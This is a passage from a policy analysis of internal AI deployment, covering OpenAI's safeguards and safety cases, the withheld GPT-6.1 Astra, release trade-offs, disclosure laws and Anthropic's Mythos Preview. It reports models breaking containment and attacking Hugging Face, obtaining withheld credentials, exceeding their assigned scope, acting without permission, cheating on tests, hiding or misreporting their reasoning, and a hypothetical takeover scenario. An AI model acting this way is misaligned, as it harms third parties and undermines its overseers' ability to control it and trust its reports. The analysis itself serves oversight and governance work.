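OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face, though the break-in had shown how urgent they were. The criticism is justified for the July incident, because staff had evidence of forbidden internet access weeks earlier and work continued. It is weaker for Astra's test results, which OpenAI announced the day after concluding that it could not rule out a Critical rating, although OpenAI had some earlier warning there too. Astra played no part in the attack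 on Hugging Face, but the internal model that took over part of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July came from the same family.

Outsiders will now be able to check some of this work. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

### Reviews between stages, and safety cases

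The system OpenAI published on 18 November applies different safeguards in research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves between stages. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Containment offers less protection once staff give the model wider access for practical work. IT之家 explains that OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring, which looks for attempts to get around security restrictions or send sensitive information to unauthorized destinations. External deployment also exposes the model to misuse by a large number of customers.

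A review before internal deployment would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because that happened during research. OpenAI wants to cover this earlier stage with safety cases.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a leading model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what such a document should cover:

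- Training should not reward the model for cheating, and developers should set limits on how often it recognises tests.
- The developer should try to break its own containment, using versions of the model from earlier in the same training run.
- Live monitoring should alert staff and be able to pause the run automatically.
- Records of what agents did should be impossible to alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

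OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Engineers usually know what an aircraft part is supposed to do, but a new model may have abilities that nobody expected. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not determine whether staff or customers may use the finished model.

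Even so, Raj reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The company was relying on documents that it could not yet write to the standard it wanted. Safety cases can still be useful, because writing one forces the developer to state its assumptions. A safety case for the ExploitGym tests would have had to explain why agents in separate runs could not communicate, but one OpenAI team had seen evidence in late May that they could. Somebody also has to check the safety case against new evidence and withdraw approval when an assumption turns out to be false, or it will be no more help than the alert that staff dismissed in June.

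### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Misalignment can also stop a release. In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had released earlier that month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its tasks and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. Jain did not mention misuse by customers as a reason.

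Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its assignment and preventing it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models when a task became difficult. Persistence also made the long-running research model useful, and it was one reason the agents in July kept working on problems that may have had no solution. A developer that trains a model only to finish more tasks may therefore make it more likely to exceed its assignments. OpenAI says it now also rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

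The decision shows that the same faults can make a model both dangerous inside the company and unfit for customers. But staff could go on using a model that passes the review for internal deployment and fails the one for release. A developer that finds a model too unreliable to sell should therefore reconsider what its own staff may use it for.

### When to stop and when to restart

The cases above suggest that a developer should stop the affected work if:

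- a model reaches a system, account or network that its task did not include, even if it has done no visible damage
- agents in separate jobs begin communicating without permission
- staff cannot establish within a fixed time that a serious alert is false
- the developer can no longer rule out a Critical ability, and the work does not meet the security standard for one.

It should restart only when:

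- staff understand what happened and have found every running version of the model, which OpenAI had not done when it resumed hacking tests on 7 July
- monitoring covers the job, especially if it is a test that runs with other safeguards switched off
- the new safeguards catch a replay of the incident and also work on cases that nobody used in building them
- someone who does not need the results has approved the restart
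- the work can begin on a small scale, with a tested way to stop it again.

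## Weighing internal-only use against release

A developer that has tested a model, or fixed it after an incident, still has to decide who should use it. The developer can sell the model, share it with approved outsiders, keep it for its own staff, cut back what the model may do inside the company, or stop using it.

| Choice | Who gains | Who bears the risk | What people learn |
|---|---|---|---|
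| General availability | Customers, the public and rival developers | Anyone an attacker can reach, and customers whose agents go wrong | How the model behaves in many kinds of work |
| Limited access | Approved users and people who rely on their software | People whom attackers reach through leaked accounts | How it behaves in the approved work |
| Internal-only use | Mainly the developer | The developer, outsiders who never agreed to the risk, and people harmed by later models | How it behaves in the developer's own work |
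| Restricted internal use | The developer, but more slowly | The same people, with less exposure | Little about how it would behave with wider access |
| Stopping | People the model might have harmed, and rivals who continue | The developer, which loses income and research | Only what existing records show |

Developers can combine these choices. OpenAI sold Astra to the public but kept its most advanced hacking abilities for a few testers.

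Restricted internal use can mean fewer users, fewer tools or closer supervision. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running code in its research systems and later restored this ability in a more limited form. OpenAI said its stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays.

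METR points out that when a developer stops using a model, the danger from that use ends, but anyone who steals the stored weights can still run the model. The developer therefore has to keep guarding the weights or delete them.

### What outsiders lose

A company can use a powerful model for months without telling anyone what it can do or what has gone wrong. OpenAI waited at least ten weeks to disclose that its long-running research model had posted results publicly, according to Transformer. Two months before the disclosure, OpenAI celebrated the same model's result in mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared harm from internal models to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

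METR argues that the public has a right to know about such risks and prepare for them. For example, people who know a model can produce convincing fake photographs can be more suspicious of photographs. Similarly, a hospital that knows AI can build exploits cheaply has a reason to install updates sooner. METR accepts that secrecy also gives some protection, since thieves may not know a model is worth stealing.

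But a developer can withhold a model without keeping it secret. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, and governments can require reports on models that are never released. Such disclosure addresses much of METR's complaint, although readers of a system card still depend on the developer's choice of tests.

A developer with fewer users also learns about fewer of its model's faults. Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview relied partly on how earlier Claude models had behaved in public use, an argument that Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls weak. The argument would be weaker still for a developer that had kept its last few models internal, because it would have no recent record of public use to compare a new model with. But building that record means that customers suffer from the faults they discover.

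When a developer withholds a model, defenders lose a useful tool. The developer can do some of their work for them, as Anthropic did when it searched open-source code and reported the flaws, but it can't search a hospital's private software unless the hospital gives it access.

### A private lead in research and power

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why a company might keep its best models internal even if it could sell them safely. An AI company's researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers. A model that does some of their work helps the company build a better model, which can do more of it. The company furthest ahead benefits most from this and extends its lead. Selling the model would give competitors the same help, so the company has a reason to sell less.

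Suppose two companies start the year at the same point in their research. One uses an unreleased model to do 18 months' worth of research in a year, while the other uses an older public model and does 14 months' worth. The first company ends the year four months ahead, and it can use its better model to widen the lead the following year.

Some evidence fits this account. Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed a hundredfold rise over six months in the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code. Anthropic's Model 2 is "heavily used" inside the company, according to SiliconANGLE. Mowshowitz gives several possible good reasons for not releasing Model 2: it may be specialised for internal tasks or too dangerous, or Anthropic may worry that releasing it would speed up other developers. A company with that last worry could be concerned about safety or about protecting its lead,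 and outsiders can't easily tell which.

The need for money pushes companies toward release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after announcing that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as in a heated battle for business customers. A company that needs sales to pay for its computers can't keep every model to itself. Keeping models internal becomes more attractive if investors will fund the company anyway, or if the research lead is worth more than the lost sales.

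Stix and colleagues also worry that a company making very rapid progress in private could gain enough influence to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. Courts, regulators and voters can only respond to power they know about. METR similarly thinks society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use incredibly powerful systems. Both were writing in 2025 about future models, and neither cited a case where this had already happened.

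Stix and colleagues propose that companies decide in advance who may use an internal model and for what, giving more access to people who need it. A dedicated board would oversee these decisions, and the company would share the model's abilities and test results with selected government agencies before staff began using it. These measures would reduce secrecy without putting a dangerous model on sale, but they would not give competitors or the public the model's benefits.

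### The argument for releasing models sooner

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from around June 2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project, argues that delaying a release can make the world less safe. The group is also behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take control from people. The author tentatively advises against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal deployment.

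The author is mainly worried about a takeover by a misaligned AI, or by one that serves a single person or a small group. It could happen in four steps:

1. A company uses a model internally to do AI research.
2. The model builds a more capable successor.
3. If the first model has harmful aims, it gives the successor harmful aims too.
4. The company releases the successor, which is capable enough to take over.

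In the scenario *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5, whose aims are settled during internal use. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after people lost the chance to intervene.

The author doubts that a company could rely on testing the successor and refusing to release it, because the model might be able to appear safe or outmanoeuvre the people making the decision. Competition would also make an extremely useful model hard to withhold, and the model could escape or be stolen.

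Delaying release also has drawbacks. If the public sees only older models, society has less time to understand new abilities and respond to them. A small group has sole use of the strongest systems, and everyone else goes without tools that could help them coordinate, judge evidence or do safety research. The author thinks a programme for selected partners, such as Project Glasswing, misses most of these benefits. For models that can almost automate AI research, the author would even reverse the usual order and have companies release a model publicly before using it for that research.

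The obvious objection to release is that people could misuse the model. The author considers the risk of catastrophic misuse "quite low" for models at the level of Mythos Preview, and tentatively believes Anthropic should have released that model soon after training it. The risk may not stay low for later models. Delaying the release of the first model with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger for weeks or months. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because gradual releases teach people about the risks and let more defenders prepare. The author thinks delay is probably harmful in the long run.

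The balance also depends on the threat. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but defenders lose less when a model refuses to help with them. The author accepts that limiting the public to models well behind the leading ones might be the best way to limit misuse, since defenders would keep a large advantage. But this would be expensive and require great discipline, and society would be less prepared for a sudden jump in the capabilities available to the public.

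The author thinks the biggest downside of release may be that it speeds up AI research elsewhere, because competitors can use the model in their own work or train new models on its output. Developers could reduce this effect by blocking such uses, as Anthropic has begun to do. The author concedes that delaying release could be a useful first step towards slowing internal use, in which case the delay's indirect benefits might outweigh its direct harm.

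The argument is not very strong as a criticism of Anthropic's decision in April. The author judges Mythos Preview by its potential to cause a global catastrophe, but a wave of attacks on hospitals could justify a few months' delay even though it would be far less severe. Early release would also have done little to prevent the takeover the author worries about, because Anthropic did not yet rely on the model for critical research without human checks.

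The argument gets stronger as models do more of the research. The break-in at Hugging Face, a few weeks after the post, confirmed that serious harm can happen before any release check. But releasing a model doesn't change what it does inside the company. Release helps only if people who have seen the model put pressure on the developer or use the model to improve their own defences. Slowing internal use addresses the danger directly, so it is the more important half of the post's advice.

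### The case for keeping a model inside at first

A developer can widen access to a model later, but it can't undo misuse. If it discovers after a month that criminals are using the model, it can close their accounts, but they will keep the exploits they built, and the model too if the developer released the weights. A delay also gives defenders time to install patches. This makes waiting attractive when a developer doesn't yet know whether its safeguards work, because a few unnecessary weeks of delay usually do less harm than a serious mistake.

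Limiting access at first also lets developers find faults under closer supervision. OpenAI cites its long-running research model in arguing for gradual deployment. It argues that tests never perfectly match real use, so a developer should start with a small, monitored group and be ready to pause or withdraw the model. The developer can then use the problems it finds to improve its tests before giving more people access. OpenAI found that when models improved on tests based on real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use.

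The experience supports starting small, but even a small deployment can have lasting effects outside the company. After the model posted its method for the public contest, a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.7, built on it in a later entry. OpenAI's argument also doesn't support keeping a model internal indefinitely. A few researchers can't reproduce the range of tasks that customers will try, so at some point the developer learns more by giving carefully chosen outsiders access than by watching the same staff for longer.

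The AI Futures author agrees that internal use can help a developer assess alignment, but would prefer that the developer first try a model in settings with lower stakes than AI research. This is sensible. Staff could use the model for documents or small, separate programs before letting it work on the code that trains its successor.

A third reason to wait is that safety researchers can use the model before anyone else does. In August, OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved jobs to more secure systems. A strong model could help researchers find faults in safeguards or build better monitors while the public still has weaker models. But a misaligned model could do some of its worst harm by sabotaging safety research, so researchers would have to check its results independently. Outside researchers also need strong models to study, and a developer could give some of them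 limited access without selling the model to everyone.

### Staff who think their strongest models are unsafe to release

By November 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies would ever be able to release their strongest models safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources. The unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

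The sources said that in internal tests the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control, mainly for two reasons. Reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. The most advanced models also sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it, which makes them harder to supervise. One researcher warned that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

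Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic was prepared to delay or withhold models at its own expense and had already put off training a recent one to allow for more security.

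The sources were anonymous, and the article gives no test results that outsiders could check. Still, their account is consistent with what the companies have published. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. The evidence justifies taking the concern seriously, but it doesn't establish how many employees share it or how dangerous the unreleased models are.

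Anthropic's reply identifies the main weakness in the proposal to use such models only internally. Withholding a model from customers addresses the risk that they will misuse it, but if the developer can't control the model, limiting it to staff doesn't make it any easier to control.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another proposal, in which companies keep their models in-house but sell narrower products based on them, for uses such as business, science and mathematics. A customer might receive a proof or a tested piece of software but be unable to give the model any other kind of instruction. This would let the public share in the benefits and make misuse harder. However, the company would run the model more often, perhaps for thousands of customers, which would give a misaligned model more opportunities to act.

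IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* also showed how far behind politicians could be. It quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year.

### Misuse risk and misalignment risk together

Much of this disagreement comes from treating "danger" as a single quantity. A developer can choose better by rating misuse and misalignment risk separately. Misuse risk counts as high if members of the public could do severe harm with the model and no safeguards could reliably stop them. Misalignment risk counts as high if the developer can't show that the model will stay within its assignments when it has the tools and access its work requires.

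| | Low misalignment risk | High misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low misuse risk | General availability with ordinary safeguards | Fewer affordances or no use, inside and outside the company |
| High misuse risk | Internal-only use or limited access. Mythos Preview belongs here, and Astra less certainly | No outside access, and fewer affordances or no use inside. GPT-6.1 Astra belongs here |

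Internal-only use suits the lower-left box, because the model does what its users want and the danger is that some users would want to do harm. Approved defenders can use it safely if the developer vets them well. Changing who uses the model doesn't solve the problem in the right-hand column.

In the earlier illustration, a developer that ran a million internal sessions a year expected 0.1 serious incidents. If a new model attempts harm 100 times as often, the expected number rises to ten, even if no outsider uses the model. If the developer then removes internet access and permission to change shared code from 95% of the sessions, and the model can't do serious harm without them, the number falls to 0.5. Stopping all the sessions would reduce it to zero.

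Removing a model's access to something can also be safer than guarding that access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI kept a few connections between its training systems and the outside for purposes such as logging. It had AI agents look for weaknesses in the services behind these connections, and the agents found some in almost every service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and now trains its leading models without live internet access.

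Mythos Preview had a high misuse risk in April because it could build exploits that earlier models could not, and Anthropic did not yet have strong enough safeguards to sell it. The misalignment risk of the final version was probably low, as Anthropic's own assessment concluded. Redwood Research examined how reliable that assessment was, and thought models at this level were unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Limited access was therefore a good choice.

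The early versions that staff used from February, however, published an employee's code and obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld, so they belonged in the right-hand column and should have had fewer affordances. Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard would be inadequate for much more capable models.

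Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI rated its hacking ability Critical, so its misuse risk without safeguards was clearly high. If the public version's filters work, that version belongs in the top row.

The evidence about Astra's misalignment is mixed. In one of OpenAI's tests, when an automated reviewer rejected an action Astra proposed, the model never tried to get around the decision. But the British AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated open-source software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, it attacked simulated targets even after the instructions had ruled out anything not listed as in scope.

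The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation. Even so, the results make it hard to call Astra's misalignment risk low for every kind of work. The risk may be low when Astra prepares documents with a person nearby and high when it works on long hacking tasks with internet access. OpenAI's monitoring is a sensible response to this uncertainty, but the hacking tasks also need tighter limits on what the model can reach.

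GPT-6.1 Astra probably had a high misuse risk too, since it succeeded a model that OpenAI had rated Critical, but OpenAI held it back because of how the model itself behaved. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it could continue a task without asking permission, sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe, and was less reliable in explaining what it had done. These faults don't prove that it would attempt a catastrophe, but they do make it hard for a person to keep it within an assignment and to tell from its report whether it stayed there.

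OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and continue refining the underlying model. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that Saachi Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company too, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". A higher standard for customers makes sense for misuse, because a developer knows its staff better than it knows the public. It makes less sense for misalignment, because a model working on its developer's training code can do more lasting damage than one preparing a customer's slides. A developer that can't tell whether a model's main risk is misuse or misalignment should start with few tools and permissions and add more one job at a time.

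## What developers must tell governments and the public

Product rules usually start to apply when a company sells the product. Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws have inherited this approach, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that the danger comes from customers. Release is also a convenient trigger because everyone can see it. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, so a regulator can learn a lot without the developer's help.

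A regulator gets none of these signals from a model that only its developer uses, and may not know that the model exists. Some other dangerous industries must give regulators information or access much earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would not affect a company that never released the model.

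Three American states require developers to disclose more, and the European Union does too, but to a lesser extent. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these rules draw on the safety frameworks companies had already written for themselves.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 | Published July 2025, optional |
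| Covers a model that is never released? | Yes | Yes, if the developer builds or runs it at least partly in New York | Yes | Partly, and the limits are unclear |
| Regular report on internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months | No separate report |
| Deadline after a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Two to ten days for the gravest kinds |
| Who reads the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency | The EU's AI Office |

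### The three state laws

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws count a model as "deployed" only when a third party can use it, so developers don't have to publish the required report on a new model until then. Separate provisions cover internal use.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also cover how they review these risks when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and how they protect unreleased weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more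 than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model evading control.

Every three months, the developer sends the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing. Only officials who need the information may see these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

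Some secrecy is reasonable, since a frank assessment could reveal weaknesses in a company's safeguards. But this secrecy means Californians can read a company's general policy on internal use without learning which models the policy applies to.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It largely follows California's law but is stricter in a few places. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour reporting period starts once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. Developers must also register before they develop or run a large model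 in New York. Registration tells officials which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have internally. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois requires independent audits, which California and New York do not. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from 1 January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level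 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a self-described policy commitment.

Audits address a common complaint about California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that officials cannot systematically check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. An auditor can compare what a company wrote with what it did. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, would let auditors see unredacted documents, although the developer could restrict copying and note-taking.

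Passing a compliance audit doesn't show that a model is safe, because a developer could faithfully follow a weak framework. Illinois also doesn't require the framework until 2028, so the first audits will come too late for any model that developers' staff are using now.

Whistleblowers may therefore matter more for the next year or two. California and Illinois protect employees who work on serious safety risks, but New York does not. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous reporting channel, give employees who use it monthly updates on their complaints, and brief directors every quarter.

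### Which incidents a developer must report

The short deadlines look less impressive next to the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is nearly identical in the three states. It covers:

- theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

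Much of what went wrong in 2026 probably falls outside this list. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if the agents had deceived the company in the way the last item describes, which lawyers could dispute. It would be similarly unclear whether a developer had to report an escaped copy of a model that had not yet hurt anyone.

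The European deadlines cover more kinds of incident. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. The deadline is two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and ten if somebody died. This is the better rule for the kinds of accident most likely to come from using a skilled hacking model internally.

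### Does European law reach a model that stays inside?

The Code of Practice is an optional way for a developer to show that it meets the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

It is less than clear whether the Act covers a model used only inside the developer. The Act regulates general-purpose models that a developer has placed on the market, which seems to exclude such a model, but an explanatory passage, Recital 97, leaves room for doubt. In the wording given by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties do not apply to a developer's own model if the developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk, the Act's term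 for those posing the greatest risks, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the Union. An unreleased model that writes most of the code behind a developer's public products could easily meet that description, but one that staff in California use only for experiments might not. Apollo Research concludes that the AI Act covers some internal deployment, but that uncertainty remains about general-purpose models. Kwon and Casper think most such models would be covered once a company connects them to its tools and starts using them, because the combined system then counts as being in service. This reading is plausible, but it relies on a long chain of inference that a regulator would have to defend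 if a company disagreed.

Even if the Act applies, officials learn much less about an internal model than about a released one. Developers who follow the Code assess risks throughout a model's life and run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when more people get access or the model gets new tools. They send the AI Office their general framework within five business days of confirming it. The detailed Model Report, with test results, sample outputs and the developer's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, is due only when the developer places the model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly describes developers carrying out the full risk process before major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. If a model stays internal, European officials may learn about the general framework and any serious accident,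 but little else.

### Mythos Preview and the February risk report

Staff at Anthropic began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On the same day, the company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and its first risk report under that policy. The report did not cover Mythos Preview. Anthropic published its assessment of the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

California's law was already in force, but under its timetable the state might not have learned about the model before the public did. If a developer had sent a quarterly summary on 23 February, the next would have been due on 23 May, more than six weeks after the public could read about the model. If a summary had been due in early March, officials could have known a month before the public.

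Anthropic's own policy set tighter deadlines, and readers soon disagreed about whether the company had met them. The policy requires risk reports to cover any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic must publish a discussion of the model within 30 days of that determination. It must also publish a discussion when it "publicly deploys" a model significantly more capable than those in the last report.

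The argument for including Mythos Preview in the February report is that Anthropic had thought the model capable enough to need the 24-hour review. Without it, anyone reading the report on 24 February got an account of the company's risks that left out the most capable model its staff were using. In Anthropic's defence, the review had just cleared the model for staff, and the company did not yet know how risky the early versions were. It may not have made the determination that would have triggered the rule.

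That defence is also the best argument against the rule. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the policy sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is in scope. If Anthropic had decided on the first day that Mythos was in scope, its risk discussion would have been due in late March. By deciding later, or not at all, it could comply without publishing one before April. The post says it is unclear whether Anthropic breached the policy, partly because nobody outside Anthropic knows what the company meant by "significant".

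The author thinks Anthropic probably broke the rule about public deployment. Some Project Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, and the author sees no principled reason to call the April expansion public but not the earlier access.

Other readers disagreed. One argued that "public deployment" naturally means that a member of the public can use the model, which was never true of Mythos Preview. Others answered that Anthropic's system card cites the public-deployment rule when explaining why it published the April assessment, so the company itself seemed to think the rule applied. The first reader suggested that Anthropic might have copied the paragraph from an earlier card, or drafted it when it still planned a general release. These readers were all outsiders, and Anthropic's published documents do not settle the question. According to the post,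 Anthropic does not plainly say in them whether Mythos Preview met the test for internal models.

The evidence does not show a clear breach of the 30-day rule. The evidence of a breach is stronger for public deployment, but it still depends on a term Anthropic had not defined. The poor drafting is the more serious failing. A company that wants credit for a promise should word it so that outsiders can tell whether it has been kept. It is safest to decide whether the promise covers an internal model before staff start using the model.

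In version 3.1, dated 2 April, Anthropic changed the wording of the test for an internal model, which now compares it with models covered in an earlier risk report instead of public ones. The change came too late to affect the 30-day question and did not add a deadline for the determination. Anthropic's August report discussed two unreleased models, as critics had wanted in February.

The Anthropic policy is voluntary, so breaching it would not in itself be illegal. But California, New York and Illinois can fine a large developer for failing to follow the framework it publishes under their laws. A promise as loosely worded as Anthropic's would be hard to enforce even in such a framework.

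California's SB 53 may separately have required a transparency report for the early access, because the law normally counts limited access as deployment and the report is due by the time access begins. The law makes an exception if the third party gets the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. That exception might cover the early access, which Anthropic described as a research programme, but it applies less clearly to partners who were already using the model to find flaws in their own software.

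### Three gaps, and a proposed template

Mythos Preview illustrates the gaps that Kwon and Casper described a month before staff began using it. The first gap is in scope, because laws in California and New York refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it. A company could therefore treat months of use by hundreds of researchers as continued testing.

A second gap arises because developers assess a model at fixed times while it keeps changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it doesn't have to report anything before the next quarterly summary. European rules call for a new assessment after a material change, but there too the developer decides which changes are material.

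The third gap is that officials receive summaries without the test data behind them, and have no independent way to find out what the company has left out. Kwon and Casper wrote before Illinois passed its law. Audits should narrow this gap from 2028 but won't close it, because an annual audit can miss a model that a company starts and stops using between audits.

In a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common template for reports on internal use, so that a single report would satisfy California, New York and the EU. Its most useful feature is that a developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which for Mythos Preview would have been in February. The developer would have to argue in the report that the model was safe to use.

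The template lists indicators for each kind of threat, and a developer would generally need to report them only for its most capable or riskiest internal model. Indicators about employees who might misuse a model would go mainly to regulators in confidence. This is sensible because the public has little use for details of how a company watches its staff, but does need to know that an unusually dangerous model exists. The template is only advice, though, and it depends on developers answering honestly, so it would work best if an auditor could check the answers.

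### Early access for the US government

The federal government has mostly relied on its own access to models and its power over exports. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

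The main evidence for this is Anthropic's experience. On 12 June, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw both. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Seeing a rival lose its two best products for 19 days gives other companies a strong reason to volunteer.

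These measures give officials influence over who outside a company gets a model, but much less over internal use, because the 30 days count back from a release. For Mythos Preview, early access would have begun on 8 March at the earliest, 12 days after staff started using the model. It would never begin for Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't intend to release. Making a company withdraw a model from customers also doesn't determine what its own staff may do with it.

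The public also learns little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that officials would not disclose details of the arrangement. Some test results should stay secret, but publishing the rules for deciding when a company may release a model would not reveal how to attack anything. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally.

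### A wait before one model builds the next

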